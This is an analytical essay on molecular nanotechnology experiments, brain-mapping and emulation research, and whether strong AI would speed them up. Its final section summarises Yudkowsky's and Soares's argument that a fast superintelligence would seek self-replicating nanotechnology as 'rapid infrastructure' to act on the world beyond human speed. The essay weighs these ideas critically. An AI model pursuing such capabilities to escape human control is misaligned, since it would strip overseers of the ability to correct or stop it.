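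*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced an exchange of letters between the two men. Drexler wrote that nobody had proposed the atom-gripping fingers Smalley criticized. Chemical bonds already hold a reactive molecule's atoms together, so a machine only has to bring the molecule to the right place at the right angle. Enzymes and ribosomes, the molecular machines of living cells, also work without fingers.

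Smalley replied that enzymes work only in water, and that biology has never made a crystal of silicon or a piece of steel. Drexler said that his factories would contain no enzymes. If two molecules gave the wrong product, engineers would change the molecules, their positions or what they were trying to make. Smalley granted that a robot arm could push molecules into reacting, but expected the wrong reaction most of the time. He thought the reactions that worked reliably would make "a very, very short list". By this point the two disagreed about how long that list was, and only experiments could settle it.

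A sympathetic article in The New Atlantis later pointed out that nobody had made a scientific case against Drexler's version of nanotechnology that held up. But that doesn't show that anyone could build what he designed.

### Jones's six challenges

At the end of 2005 Richard Jones tried to move the argument on. Soft Machines' *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology* sets out six problems, each with the research that might solve it:

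- **Stability.** Tiny machine parts are mostly surface, and surface atoms often shift into new arrangements. Some small diamond clusters, for instance, acquire a coat of graphite-like carbon. Jones wanted proper quantum calculations for particular parts.
- **Thermal noise.** At room temperature every part flexes constantly. Drexler had calculated that the tip of an arm would wobble by less than the width of an atom, but the arm's mountings would wobble too. Jones asked for simulations of whole mechanisms.
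- **Friction.** Where Jones could compare the estimates in *Nanosystems* with detailed simulations, the estimates were much too low. The extra heat would also make the parts less stable.
- **A motor.** Drexler's electric motor existed only in outline, and it needed gaps of very exact width. Jones wanted a design that specified every atom.
- **The sealed interior.** The machinery must take in raw materials while keeping out practically every stray molecule of water or oxygen. Jones asked for a valve that could do this.
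- **A route.** Somebody had to explain how to get from existing laboratory tools to the first such machine.

Jones said that if he had to referee a $50 million proposal to develop molecular nanotechnology, he would reject it but award $2 million for these preliminary studies. He rightly called a 15-year timeline "simply not credible".

Jones wrote in his book that he did not think the approach contradicted any physical law, and the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, quoted the passage. The Nanofactory Collaboration, a group of supporters around the researcher Robert Freitas, added Jones's concerns to its own list of unsolved problems. So the more careful people on both sides largely agreed on which problems remained unsolved.

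They disagreed about the route. Drexler preferred to start with soft, biology-like machines in water and work towards hard ones. Jones could not see how anyone would make that switch. Freitas wanted to build directly with scanning probe microscopes, which can move single atoms. CBN Nano Technologies took this route, and Freitas and Ralph Merkle have co-written its papers.

### Building on the probe

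A scanning tunnelling microscope holds a sharp tip less than a nanometre above a surface and applies a voltage. Electrons cross the gap by a quantum effect called tunnelling. The current falls steeply as the gap widens, so a computer can use it to map the surface atom by atom. Physicists used such a tip to position single xenon atoms in 1990. But physicists often do not know how the atoms at the end of the tip are arranged, and they need to know what is on both sides of the gap to make a particular chemical bond.

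CBN Nano's answer began with a "molecular tool", a molecule that bonds to a silicon surface and holds a reactive group away from it. Somewhereville's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry*, a co-author's account of the company's first academic paper on the subject, lists what such a molecule needs. It should be symmetrical, with a rigid body and loose legs that match the spacing of the silicon atoms. Researchers must also be confident which way up it lands. The model tool of 2025 was a germanium atom with four short arms, each ending in iodine. Three arms bond to the silicon and the fourth sticks up. Removing the fourth arm's iodine exposes a reactive group of one carbon and two hydrogen atoms.

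Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) then swapped the roles of tip and surface in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*. Their probe is a silicon pyramid, which they heat to 1,200 °C until its top is a clean, flat terrace tens of nanometres wide. They build on this terrace and scatter tall molecular tools on the silicon surface opposite. As the probe sweeps over a tool, the tool acts as the sharp tip and images the terrace. To change tips, they move the probe to another tool.

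They tested the method by pulling single hydrogen atoms off the terrace. Their tool was a rigid cage with three legs and a head of two carbon atoms, capped with iodine. After removing the cap, they turned off the voltage and moved the bare carbon towards a hydrogen atom until the atom transferred to the tool. In 27 of 28 trials, exactly one hydrogen atom came away, though in seven of them it was the wrong one. In the other trial, the tool apparently broke, the next approach went too deep, and a large area lost its hydrogen. The team then tried to remove a second atom near the first. Each of the 24 attempts removed one atom, and 21 removed the right one.

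Over the two steps, the chemistry worked in 51 of 52 trials, but the team hit its target in only 41. Some of the misses can be corrected, because scanning can move the gap left by a hydrogen atom to the neighbouring silicon atom.

### One transfer, step by step

Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, used the same kind of tool to add carbon. They worked at 4 K, four degrees above absolute zero. One transfer goes like this:

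1. The team chooses an upright tool and uses it to scan the build site, a patch of silicon covered with hydrogen.
2. Voltage pulses knock off two hydrogen atoms on opposite sides of the trough between two rows of silicon. Each leaves behind a silicon atom with a free bond.
3. Away from the site, the team raises the voltage until the iodine cap comes off the tool. The image loses detail, which confirms the change.
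4. The team lines up the tool with the midpoint between the two free bonds and turns off the voltage, so that only mechanical movement drives the reaction.
5. The probe and the tool approach and separate. If the next scan shows no change, they go 50 picometres closer, which is less than half the length of the two-carbon unit.
6. On one of these approaches, the outer carbon atom bonds to a silicon atom. As the probe withdraws, the bond between the other carbon atom and the tool's germanium snaps. In the team's simulations, the unit is left standing on the silicon for a moment, then tips across the trough and forms its second bond.
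7. The team moves to a fresh tool and scans the site again to check the result.

Having placed one unit, the team could place another beside it, or add a second unit to the first to make a chain of four carbon atoms. The success rates for a sequence that ends with two such chains side by side were:

| Step | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Place one two-carbon unit | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Place a second unit beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
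| Lengthen one unit to four carbons | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Lengthen the other unit | 27 of 32 | 84% |

Multiplying the four rates gives about a 70 per cent chance of completing the sequence without a mistake. The most common identifiable failure, in nine of the 351 attempts, was that the tool pulled off a nearby hydrogen atom instead of depositing its carbon. The team's largest pattern was an X of nine units, or 18 carbon atoms. Single units stayed intact for days to weeks at 4 K.

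The microscope shows only bright and dark patches, so the team identified what it had made by comparing them with simulated images. They matched a two-carbon unit lying across the trough. The company had also made the same unit in a different way. In *Electron-Induced Formation of C2 on Si(100) from Acetylene and Ethylene*, MacLean, Savoie and colleagues (2026) put acetylene (two carbon and two hydrogen atoms) on bare silicon and used electrons from the microscope to strip off the hydrogen. One of the products looked like the unit from the tool, which makes the identification fairly convincing. But all the evidence comes from one company, so it would be very valuable for another laboratory to repeat the work.

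### Taking silicon away

On bare silicon, without hydrogen, the same tool was much less predictable. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) reports that it left its carbon behind in 107 of 197 attempts, or 54 per cent. In many others it pulled a silicon atom out of the surface. This unpredictability limited the team to about five planned steps in a row.

The researchers wanted a tool that would always remove silicon, so they replaced the germanium atom with carbon, which holds the two-carbon head more tightly, and shortened the legs. The new tool removed silicon in all 63 attempts at 4 K and all 100 attempts at 77 K, roughly the temperature of liquid nitrogen. They used it to remove about ten atoms in sequence, cutting an L shape. When one step left a stray silicon atom on the surface, they removed it with another tool, an early form of error correction.

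### From nine transfers to a million

At a 93 per cent success rate per transfer, nine transfers in a row all succeed about half the time (0.93⁹ ≈ 0.52). An assembler would need far more than nine. A solid cube of diamond 22 nanometres wide, thousands of times narrower than a human hair, contains nearly two million atoms, so building it at two atoms per transfer would take about a million transfers.

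To have an even chance of making a million transfers without a mistake, the team would need an error rate of about 0.7 in a million. The present rate of about 7 in 100 is a hundred thousand times higher. The perfect record with silicon, 163 successes in a row, is too short to show that the team is close. A tool that failed nearly 2 per cent of the time would still produce such a run about once in twenty tries.

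Error correction would make the target easier to reach. The team scans the site after every transfer, so it can see many mistakes. If it could repair nine out of ten, the effective error rate would fall to 0.7 per cent, and it would have an even chance of completing about a hundred transfers without an unrepaired mistake. To have the same chance with a million transfers, it could leave only about one mistake in 100,000 unrepaired. A good design could also tolerate some faults, and a factory could test small parts and throw away the bad ones. But CBN Nano's structures are still attached to the silicon, and nobody has yet lifted one off and fitted it to another.

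Speed is a separate problem. If one transfer took ten minutes, including the scans, a million would take 19 years. A machine working at Drexler's speed would finish in a second, but even at that speed a single arm would be far too slow for making ordinary objects. A gram of diamond contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, and an arm placing two atoms a million times a second would need about 800 million years to build it. A factory would need some seven trillion such arms working in parallel to build it in an hour, whereas CBN Nano's method uses one tool at a time.

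Each tool also works only once. After giving up its carbon, it needs a new supply, and at present the team moves on to another molecule instead. A million spare tools spaced 100 nanometres apart would fit in a square a tenth of a millimetre wide. But chemists make these molecules in flasks and scatter them over the silicon at random, whereas an assembler would have to reload its own tools repeatedly from simple raw materials.

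The only practical way to get trillions of arms is for the machines to build more machines. CBN Nano's apparatus is far from being able to copy itself. To do so, it would have to produce a microscope, a vacuum system and a supply of liquid helium, but so far it has made only short carbon bridges with no moving parts.

### What the experiments answer

The experiments show that Smalley was wrong about fingers. A single molecule can carry carbon to a chosen place, bond it there and let go, in a vacuum, without enzymes or water. His worry about stickiness was better founded. The first tool released its carbon only about half the time on bare silicon. It became reliable when the team prepared the site with hydrogen and left exactly two free bonds. Drexler had said engineers would do this when a reaction went wrong, so he comes out of the argument better than Smalley.

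Smalley's "very, very short list" is still short, though. CBN Nano has shown it can remove hydrogen, place carbon on silicon, add carbon to carbon and remove silicon. Drexler's factory would need many more reactions, and they would have to work on complicated three-dimensional shapes. The list will probably grow, since changing just one atom and the legs of a tool made an unreliable reaction very reliable.

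The experiments mainly address one of Jones's six challenges, the route to molecular nanotechnology, by taking a first step along the one Freitas favoured. They also support Jones's concern about stability. When Blue and colleagues removed two silicon atoms from neighbouring rows, the atoms left behind spontaneously paired up in a new position, even at 4 K. A part designed with that gap would therefore not keep its intended structure. The experiments do not address Jones's challenges about the motor, friction or the sealed interior.

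Work at 4 K hardly addresses thermal noise either, because an atom at that temperature has only about a seventieth of the thermal energy it has at room temperature. The success at 77 K is encouraging, but that is only about a quarter of room temperature. In a 2008 article that the Foresight Institute quoted, Jones wrote that if rigid nanomachines worked only in the cold and in a vacuum, their economic importance would be "virtually nil". That seems too strong for a factory, which could run in a cold vacuum chamber and make products for use in ordinary conditions, but it is fair for medical nanobots, which have to work inside a living body.

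### The part AI played

AI seems to have contributed almost nothing to these experiments. Blue and colleagues report that they used Microsoft's Copilot to simulate peer reviewers' comments on their drafts, and that AI drafted none of the text or figures. The company's chemists designed and studied their tools using decades-old types of quantum-chemical calculation.

Cheaper computing did help. Some of the calculations ran on graphics processors, using a program called TeraChem. Developers train AI on the same type of chip, so this is a modest example of one cause advancing both fields.

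However, the calculations could not replace experiments. Whether a tool leaves its carbon behind depends on which of two bonds breaks first as the probe withdraws. Cowie and colleagues calculated strengths for these bonds that differed by only about 1 per cent, and in the experiment the bond calculated to be slightly stronger broke more often.

### Why it took so long

Kurzweil expected full molecular nanotechnology around 2025, but a year later there was only an 18-atom X. In his later essay on Soft Machines, Jones considers three kinds of explanation for the slow progress.

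Many of Drexler's supporters prefer a political explanation for the slow progress. They say a conservative scientific establishment blocked molecular nanotechnology and spent the money on ordinary materials science. Drexler wrote in 2003 that the "dangerous illusion" that it could not be done had impeded American progress. Jones doubts this explanation, because scientists can make their careers by proving a Nobel laureate wrong, and American disputes did not constrain researchers in China.

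The history of CBN Nano gives some support to the supporters' argument. The Canadian government and the Canadian Bank Note Company paid for a large team, and the carbon paper has 47 authors. With steady money and a single goal, the team did something that scattered academic projects had not. Jones had said in 2005 that few scientists applied for money for such work because few thought it had any chance. If Smalley's objections helped to convince scientists of that, Drexler had a point about their effect, though this was hardly a conspiracy.

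Yet the work was slow even with funding. According to Somewhereville, academic papers on diamond mechanosynthesis stopped after 2011, as patent applications replaced them, and the company's first experimental paper on its tools appeared only in 2025. Barrera and colleagues describe an earlier way of preparing a silicon probe inside the microscope that could take anywhere from a few hours to a month, with little control over the result. This fits the practical explanation, that Drexler and his followers underestimated how hard the work would be. That explanation is the best supported of the three, and it also helps explain why other countries did not do it first.

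Jones's conceptual explanation is that Drexler drew the wrong lesson from biology. Cells prove that molecular machines are possible, but their machines are soft and work in warm water, where random collisions constantly shake everything. The shaking helps the parts find one another and change shape, whereas Drexler wanted rigid parts that resist it. If Jones is right, more research on rigid machines may not achieve much more, which is one reason he doubts that AI would make the project succeed. CBN Nano's results do not test this explanation, because the team removed the water and nearly all the shaking.

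Two other lines of research support Jones by showing how much people can do with methods closer to biology. In DNA nanotechnology, which Ned Seeman founded, researchers choose the sequences of DNA strands so that matching stretches stick together and the strands assemble themselves into a planned shape. Billions of copies can form at once in a test tube. Ben Feringa shared the 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for work on synthetic molecular motors, including molecules that keep turning in one direction under light.

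Neither DNA nanotechnology nor Feringa's motors are assemblers, because DNA nanotechnology works with a narrow range of materials and the motors rotate without building anything. They could still be the start of Drexler's preferred route, since in 2003 he suggested using self-assembly to make the first molecular machines in liquid and then using those to build more precise ones. Nobody has yet shown how to get from machines that work in liquid to the dry factory.

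## Uploading on its own path: mapping and simulating animal brains

Researchers can map a brain without molecular nanotechnology by preserving it, cutting it into very thin slices and photographing each one. They have already mapped the nervous systems of worms and flies this way, using electron microscopes and, more recently, AI that only recognises shapes in images. Kurzweil expected nanobots to scan the brain, so in his forecast uploading had to wait for molecular nanotechnology. If he was right, the slow progress towards assemblers has held up uploading too.

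### Which routes need nanotechnology

The philosopher David Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes three routes:

- **Destructive uploading.** Technicians freeze a brain, work through it layer by layer, and load what they find into a computer model. Many people expect this route to work first.
- **Gradual uploading.** Tiny robots enter a living brain and each attaches itself to one neuron. The robot learns to imitate the neuron, takes its place and moves on to others, until a computer does all the work.
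- **Nondestructive uploading.** The original brain survives. The same robots could copy neurons without replacing them, or a scanner outside the head could record every synapse at work. Chalmers saw no such scanner on the horizon.

Gradual uploading needs nanorobots by definition, and nondestructive uploading needs them unless somebody invents a scanner that can map a living brain in enough detail. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and one robot per neuron would fit easily. If each were the size of a red blood cell, they would take up about 8 millilitres, less than 1 per cent of the brain. Heat would be a harder problem. If each robot used a billionth of a watt, together they would give off 86 watts, about four times as much as the brain itself. They would also have to work in warm, wet tissue, where nobody has ever run a machine of the kind Drexler designed.

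Destructive uploading needs no nanorobots, but some people might refuse it. Chalmers thinks a good enough copy would be conscious. If robots replaced a patient's neurons one at a time with parts that did the same job, she would go on saying she was conscious. He finds it far more plausible that her experience would continue than that it would vanish when one particular neuron was replaced, or fade without her noticing.

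Chalmers is much less sure that the copy would be the same person. If the scan left the original alive, most people would say that the copy was somebody else, and it is hard to see why destroying the original should change that. He leans towards thinking he would survive destructive uploading, but he would hesitate before trying it. Anyone who trusts only gradual replacement has a reason to wait for nanorobots, though an employer who wants one of Hanson's copied workers does not.

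### From a living brain to a program

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, review the methods and results for five species. For a small animal, the whole process goes roughly like this:

1. **Record.** While the animal is alive, researchers record the activity of as many neurons as they can, often with proteins that glow when a cell is active.
2. **Preserve.** They pump chemicals through the body to fix the brain's structure, then stain the cell membranes with a heavy metal such as osmium.
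3. **Slice.** A diamond knife cuts the brain into sections, typically 30 to 100 nanometres thick.
4. **Photograph.** An electron microscope takes pictures fine enough to show synapses and the thinnest axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's signals, which are only about 50 nanometres wide.
5. **Trace.** Software lines up the pictures, and neural networks follow each cell from one slice to the next and mark its synapses.
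6. **Correct.** People look for places where the software has broken one neuron into pieces or joined two together. At 20 nanometres per slice, an axon one millimetre long passes through 50,000 pictures, and one mistake can attach the rest of it to the wrong cell.
7. **Simulate.** Programmers write equations for each neuron, connect them according to the map and adjust them to fit the recordings. They may also give the simulated brain a simulated body.

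Laboratories already map and simulate the brains of small animals without an assembler or strong AI. But a map, a working simulation and a copied individual are different achievements. A wiring map does nothing by itself, just as a circuit diagram of a radio doesn't play music. A working simulation behaves like an animal of the species that was mapped. A copied individual would also have the memories and habits of the particular animal whose brain was mapped.

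Zanichelli and colleagues also distinguish simulation from emulation. A simulation only has to produce the right behaviour, whereas an emulation has to produce it through the same internal causes. A language model trained on a woman's diary could imitate her style, but it would probably make up an answer if asked about a childhood event she never wrote down. The same goes for Moravec's wearable computer that learns to imitate its owner.

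### How much detail a copy might need

In their 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation, Sandberg and Bostrom listed levels of detail at which a program might model a brain. They estimated the computing power that each level would need for a human brain, and when a million dollars would buy it. These are some of the levels:

| Level | What the model tracks | Operations per second | Year $1 million buys it |
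|---|---|---|---|
| Population model | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 2008 |
| Spiking network | Each neuron's pulses and connections | 10¹⁸ | 2019 |
| Electrophysiology | Electrical currents in each part of each cell | 10²² | 2033 |
| Metabolome | Also the concentrations of small molecules | 10²⁵ | 2044 |
| States of protein complexes | Also how proteins combine and change | 10²⁷ | 2052 |
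| Single molecules | The random behaviour of each molecule | 10⁴³ | 2111 |

Most of the experts at the workshop behind the roadmap guessed that emulation would need a level of detail between a spiking network and the metabolome. Across that range, the computing power required varies by a factor of ten million, and the dates in the last column span 25 years. Those dates are estimates of when the hardware would be affordable, assuming computing kept getting cheaper very fast. They are not forecasts of the first emulation, which also needs the scan and the equations.

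### Forty years with the worm's map

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is a millimetre long and has about 300 neurons. Researchers in Cambridge published its wiring map in 1986, after some 15 years of work. Gerry Rubin, who arrived there as a graduate student in 1971, recalls in International Business Times Australia's *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain* that the laboratory had bought a giant computer to trace the neurons. After about two years the team realised that it was nowhere near powerful enough, so they printed out the photographs and traced them with coloured pens.

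Nobody has yet turned that map into a faithful emulation. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, has produced a simulated worm that can crawl but not learn or find food. In 2024 a Chinese project called BAAIWorm modelled 136 of the worm's neurons in fine detail and connected them to a body with 96 muscles. The simulated worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical much as a real one does. But the team adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms, so the resemblance is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

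The main problem is that the map shows which neurons touch but little about how they affect each other. Recordings could supply this, but nobody has recorded more than about half of a worm's neurons at once. In 2023 Randi and colleagues, whose results Zanichelli and colleagues describe, tried a more direct method. They used light to switch on individual neurons in the worm's head and watched how others responded, measuring the effect of one neuron on another in 23,433 pairs. Signals often travelled in ways the wiring did not predict, because neurons also release chemicals that drift to cells they do not touch.

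The lag between a complete map and an emulation is therefore at least forty years for the worm. Researchers had poor tools for most of that time and little money for this goal, so the next lag could be much shorter. But a complete map of a human brain would not by itself be a good reason to expect an upload soon afterwards.

### What a fly's wiring can predict

Work on the fruit fly has gone better. In 2024 the FlyWire project published a map of an adult female's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. A second map, by Google and Janelia Research Campus in Virginia, covers a male. According to Janelia's *Male CNS Connectome*, it joins the brain and nerve cord of one animal without a break. It includes about 166,000 neurons, among them the ones that drive the legs and wings, which a simulated fly would need in order to move.

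In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated the female fly's whole brain using very simple neurons. Each neuron adds up its incoming signals, which fade over time, then fires and resets if the total gets high enough. The map supplied the connections, and an earlier analysis predicted which neurons excite others and which inhibit them. The team had only one number left to adjust, the strength of an individual synapse, which was the same throughout the brain. They set it so that a strong signal from the fly's sugar sensors made a neuron that extends the mouthparts fire at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate.

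The researchers then compared 164 of the model's predictions, such as which neurons a fly needs to start feeding, with experiments on flies. The model was right 91 per cent of the time.

This is a remarkable result for such a crude model, and the best evidence so far that wiring matters more than fine detail. But most of the tests involved feeding and grooming, which are close to reflexes and were already fairly well understood. The simulated brain is silent until someone stimulates it, whereas a real one is always active. The model also leaves out most of the slower chemical signals that make a hungry fly behave differently from a full one, and its synapses never change, so it cannot learn.

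Other teams have concentrated on the body. In 2025 Vaxenburg and colleagues presented a virtual fly with 67 body segments that walks, flies and makes sharp turns convincingly. Its controller is an ordinary artificial neural network, trained partly by trial and error and partly by imitating recordings of real flies. NeuroMechFly, a similar project, has also connected its virtual body to a model of the fly's visual system based on real wiring. A lifelike video of a virtual fly is therefore poor evidence that anyone has copied a fly's brain, unless a model of the brain's real wiring controls the body.

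### A cubic millimetre of mouse

The MICrONS consortium published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex in 2025. This tissue contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, and makes up 0.2 per cent of the brain. Before preserving it, the team recorded about 75,000 of its neurons while the mouse watched films, so researchers can compare the cells' activity with their connections in that region. Software produced the map, and most of it is still uncorrected. By January 2025 people had checked the axons of only about 1,700 neurons.

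In another 2025 project, Wang and colleagues worked without a map. They trained a neural network on 900 minutes of recordings from the mouse visual cortex, and it learned to predict how individual neurons would respond to films it had not been trained on. The network is useful for studying vision, but it is a simulation rather than an emulation because its internal connections are not those of the mouse.

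The largest comparable map of the human brain also covers about a cubic millimetre, roughly a millionth of the whole brain. It contains about 16,000 neurons, of which people had fully checked 104. Supercomputers have run simulations with nearly as many neurons as a human brain, but with simplified cells and without a real person's wiring. These simulations are more a test of the computers than of any theory of the brain.

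### From 140,000 neurons to 86 billion

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that mapping a neuron cost $16,500 for the original worm, in 2025 dollars, and about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. The last column of the table applies the lower figure to larger brains:

| Animal | Neurons | Largest synapse-level map | Cost at $100 per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Whole brain | $14 million |
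| Mouse | 70 million | 0.2% of the brain | $7 billion |
| Human | 86 billion | About a millionth of the brain | $8.6 trillion |

These figures are rough, because a large neuron from a mouse's cortex takes far more work to map than a small one from a fish. The price per neuron fell 165-fold between the worm and the zebrafish, and it would have to fall another 10,000-fold, to about a cent, before a human map cost less than a billion dollars.

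The fastest electron microscopes photograph the slices with 91 beams at once. Twenty of them running day and night would need about four years for a mouse brain. A human brain has roughly 2,400 times the volume, so imaging it in the same time would take some 48,000 microscopes. At $0.5 million to $10 million each, they would cost between $24 billion and $480 billion. The raw images would fill at least 2 zettabytes, about an eighth of all the digital storage in the world in 2025, although good compression could shrink them about a hundredfold.

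Running the simulation looks easier than making the map, at least if the simulated neurons are simple. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that each simulated mouse neuron needs 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. If human neurons need the same, a human brain would fit into the memory of 4,500 to 9,000 of the AI chips sold in 2025, far fewer than large AI companies already have.

Recording living neurons is the hardest step to scale up. The record for a mouse is about a million neurons at once, a little over 1 per cent of the brain, all near the surface because light scatters in deeper tissue. No foreseeable method would record each neuron in a whole mouse brain, let alone a human one. Researchers hope to avoid this problem by studying small animals to learn how to infer what a neuron does from its shape, connections and chemistry. If that fails, they will have to put instruments deep inside living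 brains, and Eth's argument for nanoscale probes will look much stronger.

### How much AI has cut the cost of tracing

Part of the fall from $16,500 to $100 came from better microscopes. AI's contribution is easier to isolate in the fruit fly, because two teams traced neurons in images of the same fly's brain. In 2018, tracing by hand took an average of 11.2 hours per neuron, so all 140,000 would have taken nearly 800 years of full-time work. FlyWire's neural networks did the first tracing, and people then spent about 33 working years on corrections. AI therefore cut the human labour by a factor of about 24.

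The networks do several jobs. One repairs the small gaps where blocks of tissue meet so that the picture looks continuous, Michal Januszewski of Google told reporters. Another fills in the space inside each cell membrane, tracing the neuron through the block.

Mouse neurons are harder to map because they are larger and have more complicated branches. Checking the nearby branches of a single large cell in the cortex takes a person about 40 hours, which costs $400 at $10 an hour. In 2025 Januszewski and colleagues introduced PATHFINDER, an AI system that generates many possible ways of joining the fragments and then identifies which look like real neurons. It let one person check 84 times as much tissue in the same time. At that rate, checking the large cell would take about half an hour and cost about $5. The gain may be smaller on lower-quality images.

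This is one of the few links between the three technologies that anyone has measured. AI far below human level has clearly accelerated progress towards uploading. But the saving on the whole project is smaller than the saving on one step. Zanichelli and colleagues report that checking accounted for over 95 per cent of the cost of a mouse map. If the share was exactly 95 per cent, making checking 84 times cheaper would cut the total cost about sixteenfold. Making it free would cut the total only twentyfold, because somebody would still have to slice the brain and run the microscopes.

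Some competing ideas rely on chemistry instead. The non-profit group E11 Bio gives neurons different combinations of 18 proteins, which act as barcodes, so that software can match two pieces of the same cell even if part of the picture between them is missing. In a test on mouse tissue, automatic tracing was eight times as accurate with these barcodes as with a single-colour label.

### Jones's objection: the molecule as the unit

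All these costs are based on the assumption that a map of neurons and synapses is most of what an upload needs. Richard Jones thinks such a map is not nearly enough. He wrote on Soft Machines that the brain's basic unit of computation is the molecule, not the neuron or the synapse, so people who compare the number of neurons in a brain with the number of transistors in a computer are wrong by many powers of ten.

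According to the roadmap, tracking the states of protein complexes would take a billion times as much computing as simulating a spiking network. That is 30 doublings, or about 40 years at the sixteen-month doubling time Kurzweil measured. Tracking single molecules would take 10²⁵ times as much computing as the spiking network, or about 110 years of doublings. The scan would also have to record far more detail, and an electron microscope shows very little about which molecules are where.

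Even if molecules do the computing in brains, defenders of uploading can argue that a simulation doesn't have to track them. Weather forecasters predict storms without tracking molecules of air, because averages such as pressure and temperature are enough. Jones objects, as he did in his review of Hanson's book, that evolution did not build brains in separate levels the way engineers build chips. But there is good reason to think that brains are as stable as Hanson supposed, because molecules in a warm cell constantly jostle at random, and an animal whose behaviour depended on the exact position of each one would not survive long.

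The animal results support both sides. The fly simulation leaves out nearly all the chemistry and still correctly predicts the results of most feeding and grooming experiments. Up to half of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex, yet both behave normally, so a copy would probably work despite many errors. But measurements of signals in the worm's head show that a model based only on wiring predicts many of them incorrectly.

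Both findings make sense if a coarse model is enough to reproduce behaviour that every member of a species shares, but not the differences between individuals. Those differences hardly matter for simulating a typical worm, but in a copy of a particular person they might include her memories. Only two complete fly maps exist, as The New Indian Express' *Scientists map 300 million connections in fruit fly brain* points out, so researchers cannot yet say how much one fly's brain normally differs from another's.

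### An experiment that could settle it

Zanichelli and colleagues recommend collecting every kind of data from the same small animal and finding out which kinds a model needs. Researchers would record the whole brain while the animal behaved, and switch neurons on and off with light to see how each one affects the others. They would then preserve that brain and map its wiring and important molecules.

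The last part no longer requires exotic equipment. In expansion microscopy, researchers soak brain tissue in a gel that swells in water and stretches the tissue evenly, about sixteenfold in one recent method. An ordinary light microscope can then show individual synapses, and coloured labels show which proteins they contain. The method is still slow. It took six and a half hours to photograph a thousandth of a cubic millimetre.

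Using all the data, programmers would build a series of models of the same animal. The first would include only the wiring, and each later one would add something, such as the type of each cell, the receptors at each synapse or the drifting chemical signals. Each model would have to predict how the brain responded to interventions that the programmers had not used to build it. If the predictions stopped improving once the models included cell types and receptors, Jones would be wrong about what an emulation needs. If they kept improving as more molecular detail was added, he would be right, and uploading would be much further away than the cost of a wiring map suggests.

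The worm is the cheapest animal to use, but not the most informative. Many of its neurons send smoothly varying signals instead of pulses, and it relies unusually heavily on chemicals that travel outside synapses, so Jones's view could hold for worms but not for people. A young zebrafish is transparent and has about 100,000 neurons, which fire in pulses as human neurons do. Researchers have already recorded about 70,000 neurons in one such fish for two hours while it reacted to moving patterns and flashes of light. They took only about one picture per second, so the recordings miss individual pulses. They plan to publish the wiring of the same fish. According to a Portuguese-language article, *O cérebro de uma mosca foi mapeado por completo*, a whole-brain map of the zebrafish larva that combines wiring, molecular cell types and activity is under way.

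Showing that a simulation copies a particular individual would require a further test, and flies would suit it well. Even genetically identical flies differ in lasting habits, such as whether they prefer to turn left or right. Researchers could measure this preference in a few dozen flies, map their brains, and have programmers simulate them from the maps without knowing which fly was which. If the simulated flies turned the same way as the originals much more often than expected by chance, the maps would have captured something individual. In a harder version, researchers would train some of the flies to avoid a smell before the scan and check whether their simulations avoided it too.

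## Whether strong AI would quickly deliver the other two

AI is now so far ahead that the three technologies can arrive together only if AI greatly speeds up the other two. Without that help, assemblers look distant. In *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research*, Snodin (2022) made a "wild guess" that advanced nanotechnology had a 1 to 2 per cent chance of arriving within a couple of decades if nobody built transformative AI first. Anyone who accepts a similar figure but expects assemblers by the 2040s is relying almost entirely on AI to speed up their development.

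### A civilisation in a box

Yudkowsky argued for a very short lag in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He asked readers to imagine a human civilisation shut in a box, able to affect the outside world only through mechanical arms that moved a few thousandths of a millimetre per second. Its people would put all their creativity into finding the quickest way to get faster arms. A mind that thought a million times faster than a person would be in a similar position, because human hands would hardly seem to move to it. Yudkowsky expected it to look for "rapid infrastructure", meaning tools that could change the world on a large scale at roughly its own speed.

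Molecular nanotechnology would suit this purpose because very small machines can work very fast. Atoms are also a plentiful supply of identical parts, so the machines could build copies of themselves. Yudkowsky outlined one possible route, from designed proteins to crude molecular machines and then to better ones, and guessed that it might "imaginably" take about a week. A week would seem like 19,000 years to a mind running a million times faster than normal. He thought such a mind might well find a better route in that time.

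A week is about right if everything works the first time. If some of the AI's molecules fold wrongly or stick to the wrong things, and it needs fifty week-long rounds of making and testing, the job takes about a year. Five hundred rounds would take nearly ten years. Yudkowsky expected so few rounds because the AI would have thought about each one for so long.

He returned to the subject with Nate Soares in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They start with algae, which are solar-powered factories that can copy themselves in less than a day. The ribosomes inside algae build whatever protein their instructions describe. They argue that a good engineer could do much better, because evolution is slow and limited. A mutation that improves an animal's reproduction by 3 per cent, which is a lot, takes 768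 generations on average to spread through a population of 100,000. Evolution also has great trouble with any improvement that needs several changes at once, each useless without the others.

They add that proteins are a weak building material. Most of the forces that hold a folded protein in shape are far weaker than the bonds in diamond, which makes proteins easier for evolution to modify. But proteins can put stronger materials in place, as they do when the body makes bone. An engineer could therefore use ribosomes to make proteins, then use those proteins to make tools out of a harder material.

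Yudkowsky and Soares's best guess is that working all this out is "mostly like a cognitive challenge" and that the testing need not take very long. They say their book's argument doesn't depend on this guess. They expect superintelligences to think at least 10,000 times faster than people, which would make a week seem like about 190 years. Yudkowsky assumed a greater speed in 2008.

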